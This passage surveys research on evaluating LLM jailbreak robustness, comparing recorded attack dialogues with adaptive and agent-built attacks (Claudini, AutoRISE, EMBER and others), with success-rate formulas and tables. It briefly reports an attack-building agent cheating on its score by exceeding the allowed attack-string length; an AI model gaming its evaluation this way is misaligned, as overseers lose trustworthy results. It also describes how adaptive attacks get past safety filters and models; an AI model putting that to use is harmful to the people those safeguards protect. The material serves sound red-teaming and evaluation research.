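*Claudini* differs most from the attacks in a multi-turn benchmark. Its agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, started with more than 30 published attack algorithms and their results. These algorithms use the target's gradients to find a short string of tokens that forces a chosen output. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so the algorithms can't be run directly against a commercial model whose weights are secret. They also produce strings instead of dialogues.

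The safety filter in the first test was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, in two independent runs of 100 versions each. The best versions from the two runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of the 40 held-out queries. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the best versions were chosen by their success on those same queries.

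In the second test, the agent developed its algorithms on three small models, trying to make them output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used the finished algorithms to compute new attack strings for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Because the agent had not adapted its algorithms to this defense, the perfect score is evidence that it had built a better general-purpose optimizer. The score does not show how much more an agent could gain by studying the defense.

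Most of the improvement came from combining known methods and tuning their settings. The agent did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Late in one run, it began to cheat, for example by making the attack string longer than the rules allowed. This improved its score on the development query but did not help on the held-out queries.

AutoRISE, a method by Gautam and colleagues, uses only a model's text replies, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. It still produces single prompts. An agent edits the Python program that generates them, and a fixed evaluation script runs the program. Three judge models assess the results, and the script reports which attacks failed on which targets. An edit is kept only if it raises a score based mainly on the success rate, with smaller rewards for variety and coverage.

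Gautam and colleagues compared three versions of the agent on GPT-4.1 to see how much the freedom to rewrite the program mattered. The version that could change only numerical settings averaged a 46% success rate in the later cycles. The version that could also add new prompt templates reached 64%, and the one that could rewrite the whole program reached 79%. The comparison covers a single target, and the rates come from the search itself, not from held-out cases.

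In a separate run, the agent attacked two models with stronger safeguards, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The techniques in the starting program succeeded only 1–2% of the time, and the agent then added two others that produced 97% of the successful attacks in that run. Its instructions had included hints for attacking such models, so the two techniques may not have been new to the field. A dataset recorded from the starting program would still have made both models look almost perfectly safe, and MT-JailBench might have done the same if its attacker lacked the two techniques.

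Successful attack prompts from AutoRISE often fail when reused. Gautam and colleagues saved 200 successful prompts from a run against four weaker models and sent them unchanged to other targets. The 40.0% average success rate in the table covers a range from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of one of the development models, to 3% on GPT-5.2. In repeated tests on the same target, only about 29% of the successful prompts from the stronger-model run worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, because models choose their words partly at random. The overall success rates were much more stable.

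In Mao and colleagues' work, the attacker saves explanations of why attacks work instead of prompts or code. They tested it on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each running three models, using attacks that included multi-turn requests and prompt injections. Before designing an attack, the attacker records why it should work and what result would prove that explanation wrong. It keeps an explanation only after confirming it repeatedly, and stores it with the condition the attack depends on. Saved attacks alone are hard to interpret in any recorded dataset, because when one fails on a new target, the weakness may be gone or the wording may not suit that target. An explanation lets the attacker write new wording to find out which.

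For the held-out test, Mao and colleagues froze the collection of explanations and allowed one attack per case, with no retries or feedback. Their method beat the best competing search method, an adapted version of AutoRISE that scored 32.8%, by 14 points. Part of that lead may come from the choice of models, since they used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to discover attacks, while most competitors used Qwen-3.7-Max. When they repeated their search with Qwen against one of the target models, their method tied with the best competitor on one of three benchmarks, led by one point on another, and kept a clear lead only on the third, 33.9% to 23.2%.

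Success during discovery poorly predicted success afterwards. In one setting, Mao and colleagues removed the component that audits the explanations. The success rate during discovery fell only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the held-out rate fell by 17.8 points.

Mao and colleagues also sent the three benchmarks' published attacks to the targets unchanged. These attacks succeeded about 37% of the time on average, more often than any of the competing search methods, and on one benchmark they slightly outperformed the new method too. All three benchmarks date from 2026, so the recorded attacks were still recent, and the competing methods had only one try at each case.

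## Why do recorded attack dialogues lose force against a new target?

Mao and colleagues replayed benchmark attacks that were still recent. When an older set of attacks causes few failures in a new target, the score doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by trying again.

### Two success rates

A static benchmark contains $n$ recorded attacks. Attack $x_i$ may be one message or a whole series, and $y_i$ is the behavior it aims at. A tester sends each attack once to a target $f$, and the judge $c$ returns 1 or 0. The success rate over the fixed set is

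$$R_{\text{fixed}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

An adaptive search starts from a list of $m$ behaviors and allows an attacker $A$ up to $k$ attempts at each. Let $p_{i,j}$ be the probability that attempt $j$ at behavior $i$ succeeds if all earlier attempts at it have failed. The attacker misses a behavior only when every attempt fails, so the expected success rate with budget $k$ is

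$$R_k(f,A)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_{i,j})\Big]$$

The probabilities $p_{i,j}$ describe attacks that $A$ would write for this target, and they can rise as $A$ learns from failure. None of them appears in $R_{\text{fixed}}$, which depends on attacks written earlier, usually for another model.

Suppose the attacker learns nothing, so that every attempt at behavior $i$ has the same probability of success, $\theta_i$. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, study this case. They write ASR@1 for the success rate with one attempt and ASR@$N$ for the rate with $N$ independent attempts:

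$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\big]$$

Even in this simple case, the rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many. Here are two invented targets with the same ASR@1:

| Target | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every behavior yields with probability 2% per attempt | 2% | 26% | 87% |
| 2% of behaviors always yield, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

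For a given ASR@1, the formula gives its highest value when every behavior has the same probability of success and its lowest when each probability is 0 or 1. A 2% success rate on one attempt could therefore mean anywhere from 2% to 87% after 100 independent attempts, and an attacker who learns from earlier attempts could do better.

One attempt at each of a hundred behaviors would produce about two successes on either target. If a tester estimates each $\theta_i$ from that one attempt, every estimate is 0 or 1, and the formula returns 2% for any number of attempts. Even with 100 attempts per behavior, the estimate is zero for any behavior those attempts never elicited, although a thousand attempts would elicit some of them.

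Feng and colleagues get around this by assuming that the $\theta_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$ this gives

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of behaviors that haven't yielded shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, a hundred times as many attempts cut it to a tenth. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Using 100 attempts per behavior, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Inserting the observed frequencies directly into the earlier formula gave an average error of 12.0 points.

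The method needs repeated attempts at the same behaviors with the same attack procedure. Someone who has only a replay score can't use it.

### Attacks kept because they worked

The people who build a set of recorded attacks often discard the failures. On the model that produced it, such a set has a success rate of 100% by construction, and part of that is luck. Suppose half of a team's candidate attacks succeed 90% of the time and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The team tries each one once and saves those that work. The expected success rate when it repeats the saved attacks on the same model is

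$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\theta]}=\frac{(0.9^2+0.1^2)/2}{(0.9+0.1)/2}=82\%$$

The measured rate has dropped by 18 points although nobody has changed the model.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, looked for this effect in four automated attacks, including PAIR and Crescendo, on five open models. They counted a prompt as successful only if it passed the judge in every evaluation. When they raised the number of evaluations from one to ten, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The rates stopped falling when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so the luck in this experiment came mostly from how the judge scored borderline answers. When they saved only prompts that had already passed ten times, the share that later passed ten evaluations rose by 12 to 30 points. The evaluation set had only ten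 prompts, each worth 10 points, so these sizes are rough. Anyone assembling a new dataset could apply the same filter with little extra work.

Selecting attacks that succeeded against one model also ties them to that model's weaknesses. Li and colleagues kept dialogues that had beaten one of four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, and their red teamers needed 13 to 17 minutes on average to find a successful one. They spent most of that time finding out what worked on that version, and a later model may not have the same weaknesses.

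Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of bias on ordinary language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four standard tests of inference and common sense and removed the questions that were easy for an "adversary" model, repeating this with 18 different adversaries. Stronger adversaries left questions that were harder for nearly every model. On one inference test, most models scored 80 to 90% on the full set, and none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest adversary. But the ranking of the models changed with the adversary, and models that shared the adversary's pretrained base did especially badly. Two datasets of questions that people had written to defeat a particular model showed signs of the same bias.

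The models were small by current standards and the questions had nothing to do with safety, so the effect sizes don't carry over to jailbreaks. But the selection works the same way. A dialogue set built from one model's failures will make an unrelated new model look better than that model, even if the two are equally easy to attack from scratch.

### Messages that answer another model's replies

The bookshop customer asked about the doctor's train ticket because the assistant had become vague about the doctor. Suppose somebody records the customer's questions and sends them to another shop's assistant. If the second assistant talks freely about the doctor but becomes vague about the cook, the question about the train ticket is wasted, and nobody follows up on the cook.

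Testers can handle the mismatch in several ways, and each has a cost. Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025), in *CONFETTI*, describe three for assistants that carry out tasks such as booking travel:

- A simulated user can respond to what the model says, but the simulator's own mistakes may obscure the model's performance.
- Messages written in advance are easy to repeat, but they assume that the conversation will follow a certain path and penalize a model that takes another.
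- A complete recorded history, including another model's or a person's replies, lets testers compare models on exactly the same turn. The model then never has to deal with the results of its own earlier answers.

Alkhouli and colleagues chose to use the recorded history. One large model seemed to do better as conversations grew longer, possibly because the correct replies in the history served as examples. A history in which another model complies with an attacker might likewise influence a new target.

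*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) provides the most direct measurements of replay mismatch, though its benchmark tests ordinary tasks and contains no attacks. In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees agrees to supply a coffee shop and then keeps adding commitments. When the owner asks for a rollout plan, a good assistant points out that the bakery can't meet them all. A simulated user reveals the facts turn by turn and reacts to the assistant's answers.

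On 200 matched cases, models passed 36.5% of the time with the reactive user and 35.0% when they received user messages frozen from an earlier conversation. From those averages, replay looks harmless. Chen and colleagues then picked pairs of models that had received opposite verdicts on the same scenario and gave one model material from the other's conversation:

| Material reused | Failures that became passes (%) | Passes that became failures (%) | Verdicts changed when a model reused its own conversation (%) |
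|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages only | 45.8 | 54.2 | 3.6 |
| Whole dialogue up to the final answer | 62.5 | 60.4 | 0.0 |

About half of the verdicts flipped to match the model that had produced the conversation. The flips went in both directions, so the averages stayed almost level. Chen and colleagues chose only pairs that had disagreed, so these percentages don't estimate how often replay changes a verdict in general. But the last column makes it unlikely that random variation caused most of the flips.

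Mismatch may not always weaken an attack. In TurnFlow, the borrowed messages tended to reproduce the original outcome, which for a recorded jailbreak was a success. A replay may therefore exaggerate a target's weakness as well as hide it. How often each happens with attack dialogues is an open question that TurnFlow's tasks can't answer.

Attack dialogues may also depend less on their early turns than the bookshop example suggests. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful multi-turn attacks, deleted messages from the beginning and sent the rest, unedited, to the same target in a new conversation, where the target wrote fresh replies. For each attack, they looked for the shortest run of final messages that still got the original score from the judge. Among 111 successful five-turn attacks by one method, this run averaged 51% of the messages. A second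 attack method gave similar results.

So roughly half of the messages had helped the attacker find the later ones but weren't needed to repeat the attack. This limits how much of the decay can come from mismatched early replies. Wei and colleagues tested the shortened attacks only on the original target, so the result doesn't show how they would do on a different one. However, *SEMA-Auto* (2026), which introduces an attacker that reads each reply, gives ignoring the target's replies as a reason why attacks planned in advance transfer poorly.

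### A fixed number of attempts

The public Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks set has only about 1.3 conversations per distinct aim, while an attacker can keep trying for as long as time, money and the provider's account limits allow.

The number of attempts allowed per behavior can change which attack looks most dangerous. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini on 159 HarmBench behaviors with two methods. One randomly alters letters and capitals in the request, and the other uses a trained model to write a suffix. The trained model had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but by 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of behaviors and the trained model on 75.2%.

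The ranking of defenses can reverse in the same way. If one target has a small chance of failing on each of many behaviors and another always fails on a few, the second looks worse in a replay, but the first looks worse after a day of persistent attacks.

A tester could send each recorded dialogue many times. This would catch some additional failures, since a target that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer when someone repeats it, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes. But every attempt uses the same wording, so if a target reliably recognizes that wording, the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

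### Defenses built with known attacks in view

Developers can train on public attack dialogues, or tune a filter against them, without trying to cheat. Published attacks are the natural material for building a defense, and they also spread into the web text that later models learn from.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models, from seven organizations, that screen messages for harmful content. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks. One proposed explanation is that the developers' training data included the benchmark prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, so the size of the drop is not a reliable measure of contamination.

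A defense can also learn something more general than the attacks in its training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that adjusts selected parts of a model's attention mechanism. One version, trained only on plain harmful requests without any jailbreak wording, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, so memorized attack wording can't explain its result. Another version, trained on plain requests and two families of jailbreaks, rejected 96.6%. Both refused about 10% of harmless requests in a test designed to provoke needless refusals.

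The attacks in this test were still fixed, and nobody had written them to beat AttentionSwitch. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses based on prompts or training that block a fixed set of attacks often fail once an attacker adapts to them. A high rejection rate on recorded dialogues could come from memorized wording, general resistance, or a defense that happens to stop these attacks but not new ones.

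### Search and replay on the same targets

The causes above usually act together, but *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates some of them in controlled experiments. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, mostly prompt injections or attempts to extract private data. In one, the target assesses a company's suppliers, and the attacker controls one supplier's answers to a questionnaire. The attack succeeds if the target gives that supplier a security score of at least 70. A program checks the output, so most verdicts don't depend on a judge model.

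Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target, giving nine pairings. Each pairing ran five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the first success. The attacker kept its earlier messages, the target's replies and the scoring program's feedback, while the target started each round in a new session with no memory of earlier rounds.

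"Multi-turn" therefore has an unusual meaning in this benchmark. The attacker uses the record $D_{k-1}$ to adapt between attempts, but each attempt starts with an empty conversation history $h_t$.

To find the success rate for a smaller budget, Jain and colleagues counted only the successes that had occurred by a given round:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | All targets (%) |
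|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

Two of the three targets would have shown no failures in a one-round test. Failure rates were still rising when the battles ended after 15 rounds, so they had not reached their maximum.

The attackers could have reached 11.4% by luck, without learning anything. At the observed first-round rate of 0.3%, fifteen independent attempts would succeed in at most about 4.7% of battles. But the attackers succeeded in only three battles in the first round, so the true first-round rate could be high enough to account for the whole rise.

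A separate control provides better evidence. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues showed some attackers the history of their earlier attempts and the target's replies, and withheld it from others. Each attacker had 15 attempts. Those with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. In two of the 13 wins, the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, and excluding those leaves 11 of 36. Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of the 13 and GPT-5.4 won two, so the benefit of the history depended heavily on the attacking model.

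Jain and colleagues then replayed the message sequences from 62 successful battles, running each sequence three times against each of the three targets, for 558 trials in all. They again sent each message to a new session. The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the target on which they had originally worked, and in 44 of 372 trials (11.8%) against the other two.

When replayed against the same target, the recordings lost about a third of their successes, because each attack had been saved after a single win and some of those wins were luck. Changing the target caused a much larger loss. Mismatched conversation history can't explain that loss, because each message was sent to the target on its own, with no earlier turns.

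The average for new targets conceals large differences:

| Attacks found against | Success on Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Success on GPT-5.4 (%) | Success on Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.4 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8 | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6 | 5.3 | 73.7 |

Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked just as well on Gemini, but attacks found against Gemini hardly ever worked on GPT-5.4. That one pairing supplied 26 of the 44 successes on new targets. Without it, the success rate on new targets falls from 11.8% to about 5.4%. The figures for attacks found against Claude and GPT-5.4 are based on only 12 sequences each, so individual entries in the table could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

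The main experiment also had small samples, with only five battles for most combinations of scenario, attacker and target. The difference between Claude's 7.9% and GPT-5.4's 9.5% could easily be due to chance. The scoring programs also missed some leaks. A broader check that searched the whole output for forbidden material counted 152 successes instead of 108, which would raise the overall rate from 11.4% to 16.1%. An open competition with the same scenarios added thousands of battles, but all on one open model.

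For long conversations, the most important detail is that each round starts a new session. In another experiment on three scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 battles (57.4%) when the target kept no memory of earlier attempts. With memory, and with the attacker's instructions unchanged, they succeeded in 17 of 54 (31.5%). A target apparently becomes harder to attack when it retains a series of failed attempts.

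Those instructions wrongly told the attacker that the target would forget. Jain and colleagues therefore tried instructions written for a continuing conversation, and the success rate fell further, to 8 of 54 (14.8%). They tested only one such set of instructions, and a better approach to long conversations might reverse the result. For now, the rise from nearly zero to between 7.9% and 16.8% applies to attackers who can start over as often as they like. Many chat services do let users open a new conversation after a refusal.

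### Recorded attacks that keep working

Attacks other than those against GPT-5.4 have also worked on new targets. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defenses, created attacks on one model and tried them on others. Several methods, including PAIR, succeeded more often on the new targets than on the original one, probably because the original was more capable or more cautious, so an attack that could beat it could easily beat the others. Phang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since questions that survived a strong adversary were hard for almost every model.

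Recorded attacks do sometimes work against stronger models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 conversations developed on a single open model and replayed them to GPT-5. Of these, 28 reached at least 4 on a harm scale from 0 to 5, a transfer rate of 70%. Only seven reached 5, the score that Hagendorff and colleagues required for a success in their own tests, and by that standard the rate was 17.5%. In the same study, conversations recorded on smaller open models did poorly against the largest open model.

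The attacker in *SEMA* doesn't see the target's replies, so its later messages can't refer to answers that a new target never gave. After its dialogues were filtered on one small model, they succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini between 78% and 93% of the time. Most of the saved prompts that Gautam and colleagues reused had also worked on GPT-4.1-mini.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones against the strongest recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that static attacks, which disguised the text of a request, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. Adaptive attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. The two kinds of attack used different techniques, so adaptation may account for only part of the difference.

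The same study tested an update to Fable 5, and the adaptive success rate rose to 8.2%. Single persuasive messages, which had worked 0.4% of the time on the original release, worked 7.6% of the time on the update. A tester who had dropped such messages because they had almost stopped working would have missed the change.

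## How soon do fixed tests stop finding failures?

Some fixed tests stop finding failures within months, while others still find many in newer models. A test of whether a model sticks to a correct answer, published in February 2024, found no failures in a model released that July. The human jailbreaks recorded in mid-2024 still worked 40% to 70% of the time on two small commercial models from 2025.

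### Saturation and what can cause it

A test is *saturated* when it finds so few failures that it no longer separates the models under comparison. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds that the scores must be close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. It calls a benchmark *stagnated* if the leading models score alike at a lower level. For example, a jailbreak test that broke every leading model 60% of the time would be stagnated, because it would still find failures but couldn't rank the models.

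Their saturation index compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best $s_5$ on a test of $n$ items:

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

SE is the expected noise in the difference between the two scores. $S$ approaches 1 when the difference is small relative to the noise. The ordinary formula for sampling error has $\alpha=1$, but Akhtar and colleagues use 0.5 so that very large tests don't dominate their results.

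The choice of $\alpha$ greatly affects the index. If the best model resists 98% of 537 recorded dialogues and the fifth-best resists 95%, the index is 0.73 (high saturation) with $\alpha=0.5$ and below 0.001 (very low saturation) with $\alpha=1$.

Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. When they changed $\alpha$ to 1, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same label. The link with age is therefore more trustworthy than the estimate that nearly half were saturated.

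Those benchmarks cover areas such as reasoning and coding, where a saturated test can simply mean that models have mastered the task. A saturated attack test is harder to interpret because an attacker can change the task. The models may have improved, so that other attacks fail too. They may have learned the test, through training on its messages or on close copies. Or their failures may have moved to places the test doesn't look. New attacks can help to tell these explanations apart:

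| Explanation | Recorded messages | New messages of the same kind | Attacks fitted to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models improved | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| They learned the test | Fail | Work | Work |
| Their failures moved | Fail | Fail | Work |

All of these explanations can be partly true of the same model. If models often learned the test, keeping its items private should delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found little sign that it did, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

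Developers have the same problem with their internal tests. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that recent models passed its standard test of disallowed requests almost perfectly, and that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI introduced a harder set based on conversations representative of real use. In the GPT-5.5 report, it explains that it made this set difficult on purpose, so lower scores don't mean that the models got worse. It was still using the set in its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI also added tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm.

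### Fixed tests against a trained attacker

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared fixed tests with an attacker trained separately on each new model. They divide methods for writing test conversations into three families, according to what the writer learns from the target:

- Methods based on prior knowledge write messages without seeing the target's replies. Recorded benchmarks belong here.
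- Offline methods learn from the target's replies to messages from another source, or read its earlier replies in the current conversation.
- Online methods send their own messages to the target, score the replies, and train on the scores.

An attacker that only reads earlier replies is closed-loop, but it counts as offline in this scheme because it doesn't learn from the results of its own messages.

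The online method is called EMBER. Its attacker is Qwen3 4B, a small open model trained by reinforcement learning. One version writes a single message, and the other writes two, with a reply from the target in between. Huang and colleagues used three tasks:

| Task | Cases | What counts as a failure | Fixed test used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-affirmation | 73 | The model takes back a correct answer when the user wrongly objects | MT-Bench-101 |
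| Inference memory | 20 | The model ignores a preference the user mentioned earlier | MultiChallenge |
| Jailbreaking | 574 | The model produces a specified kind of harmful content | None |

MT-Bench-101 and MultiChallenge are benchmarks of ordinary conversation. The study covers eight open models in total, but EMBER attacked only the five newer ones. Their failure rates on the first two tasks were:

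| Target | Self-affirmation: fixed test (%) | EMBER, one message (%) | EMBER, two messages (%) | Memory: fixed test (%) | EMBER, one message (%) | EMBER, two messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.6 | 58.0 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 16.2 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 43.8 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
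| Qwen3 32B | 1.4 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 16.2 |

The self-affirmation results are the clearest case of a fixed test going stale. MT-Bench-101, released in February 2024, still found failures in Mistral's model from that May, but none in Llama 3.1 8B, released two months after that. EMBER made the same Llama model retract correct answers about half the time.

Most of the fixed messages express mild doubt or ask whether another answer might be right, whereas against the Llama and Qwen models, EMBER mostly settled on blunt accusations of error. These models had apparently become good at resisting polite challenges but not rude ones.

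Huang and colleagues conclude that the failures shifted. Alternatively, older models may also have given in to blunt accusations, which the fixed test did not include. Running EMBER on the older models would help settle this, but the study reports no such runs. Either way, the near-zero scores misrepresented how firmly the models held to correct answers.

Memorization of the test items is a less likely explanation, though the evidence is thin. An untrained copy of the attacker wrote new messages for the same task, and these succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time. If the models had only memorized the old wording, new wording should have worked better. But the untrained attacker was also weak against Mistral, where it succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the fixed test, so its failures are weak evidence about the other models.

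EMBER's success rate may also be somewhat inflated. Training rewarded the attacker for getting the target to say it had made a mistake, but a model can say so without really changing its answer. In one published example, Llama 3.1 apologized for its answer about the speed of a search algorithm, then repeated most of that answer with a wrong exception added. Huang and colleagues also cut the targets' replies off at 128 tokens and turned off Qwen3's reasoning, so the success rates may differ in normal use.

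The memory results don't show the same pattern. On three of the five models, the fixed test found more failures than either version of EMBER. Its average failure rate across the five was 25%, against 19% for the better version of EMBER. It did poorly only on the two largest Qwen3 models. These were released together with the 8B model, which failed 35% of the time, so size explains the drop better than age does. The test has only 20 cases, so a score of 5% means a single failure.

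### The headline figures and the cost of EMBER

The paper's summary gives average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on the three tasks, where fixed tests "find few or even no failure cases". These averages match the table only if you take the better version of EMBER for each model. The choice makes little difference on self-affirmation, where the one-message version averaged 42% and the two-message version 39%.

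On jailbreaking, the one-message version averaged 77%, far above the two-message version's 35%. Since this task starts with no earlier conversation, the 77% comes almost entirely from single-turn attacks. Huang and colleagues suggest that longer attacks are harder to train because it is hard to trace the reward to a particular message.

The jailbreaking task also had no recorded dialogues for comparison. The only method without access to the target was the untrained attacker, which averaged about 4%. Huang and colleagues mention Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks and SafeDialBench among existing static benchmarks but didn't replay either one. Their study is evidence that a trained attacker beats an untrained one at jailbreaking small open models, but it doesn't establish that recorded jailbreaks had stopped working on those models.

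According to the paper, EMBER needed a few thousand queries to the target. The reported training settings imply about 7,000 attack messages for self-affirmation, 1,900 for memory and 18,000 for jailbreaking in the one-message version. The paper counts only unique queries, so its totals may be lower. The offline method used 140,000 recorded conversations for each target and averaged about 10% on self-affirmation, 0% on memory and 14% on jailbreaking.

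That cost covers training an attacker for one target. EMBER tended to settle on one attack pattern for each model, and a trained attacker's success against another model family depended on which model it had trained against. If researchers saved EMBER's messages as a new benchmark, many of those messages would probably go stale too.

### New prompts that nobody fitted to the target

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tried a remedy that needed fewer resources, generating new prompts without training an attacker on each target. Their system writes test items on safety, false statements, needless refusals and privacy. The 1,768 safety prompts draw on reports of real AI incidents and existing collections of harmful requests. All are short single messages, so this is not a multi-turn test.

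Deniz and colleagues compared the results with aiXamine, an established leaderboard built on fixed tests. Five models that scored at least 93% there gave safe answers to fewer than 70% of the new prompts, while others held steady or improved:

| Model | Fixed leaderboard (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 69.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 97.0 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8 | 51.7 |
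| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6 | 99.1 |

The two columns measure different things, so they don't establish that five models had learned the old test, although they first appear to. The leaderboard's safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two run its output through a filter for offensive or harmful language. The new prompts test only refusal.

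This difference explains most of the disagreement in ranking. Deniz and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Between the full leaderboard score and the new prompts, $\tau$ was −0.016. With only the seven refusal tests included, it rose to 0.670, so roughly five out of six pairs of models came in the same order on both. The old refusal tests could still rank models. If some developers had trained on those tests much more heavily than others, the two rankings should have agreed less.

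The lower scores also come partly from how Deniz and colleagues chose the prompts. They tested candidate prompts on a separate group of models and favored those that many models failed but others passed. A set chosen this way will produce lower scores than an ordinary sample of harmful requests, even on a model whose safety hasn't changed.

The choice of judge affects the size of the drop even more. The main judge was a safety model from OpenAI. A second judge, Llama Guard 4, rated the same five models safe on 86% to 96% of the prompts. It has no category for some of the harms in the test, such as manipulation, so it probably misses some failures.

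The paper's figures from the main judge are also inconsistent, with Gemma 3 27B rated 85.5% safe in the main results but 13.5% safe in the comparison of judges. This weakens the paper's finding that the new prompts revealed a gap of 8.3 points between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, compared with only 1.1 on the leaderboard. The numbers are too uncertain to show that the leaderboard hid a larger gap, although a nearly saturated test could easily do so.

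Some models did well on both the old and the new prompts, as they would if they had improved. Part of that success may come from refusing too much. The tested models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused about a third of the harmless questions in a companion test, and Qwen3.5 27B about a sixth. A tester who sees failures disappear from a fixed attack set should therefore check whether the model still answers ordinary questions.

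### Recorded jailbreaks on newer models

The best evidence on how Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks has aged comes from Song and colleagues, who replayed it to five small models. They counted successes on one try and within ten, using two judges:

| Target | One try, Llama Guard (%) | One try, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Ten tries, Llama Guard (%) | Ten tries, GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 29.3 | 4.8 | 60.8 | 26.0 |
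| Qwen3 8B | 43.7 | 16.8 | 71.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 51.2 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.1 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.2 | 70.1 | 55.7 | 82.9 |

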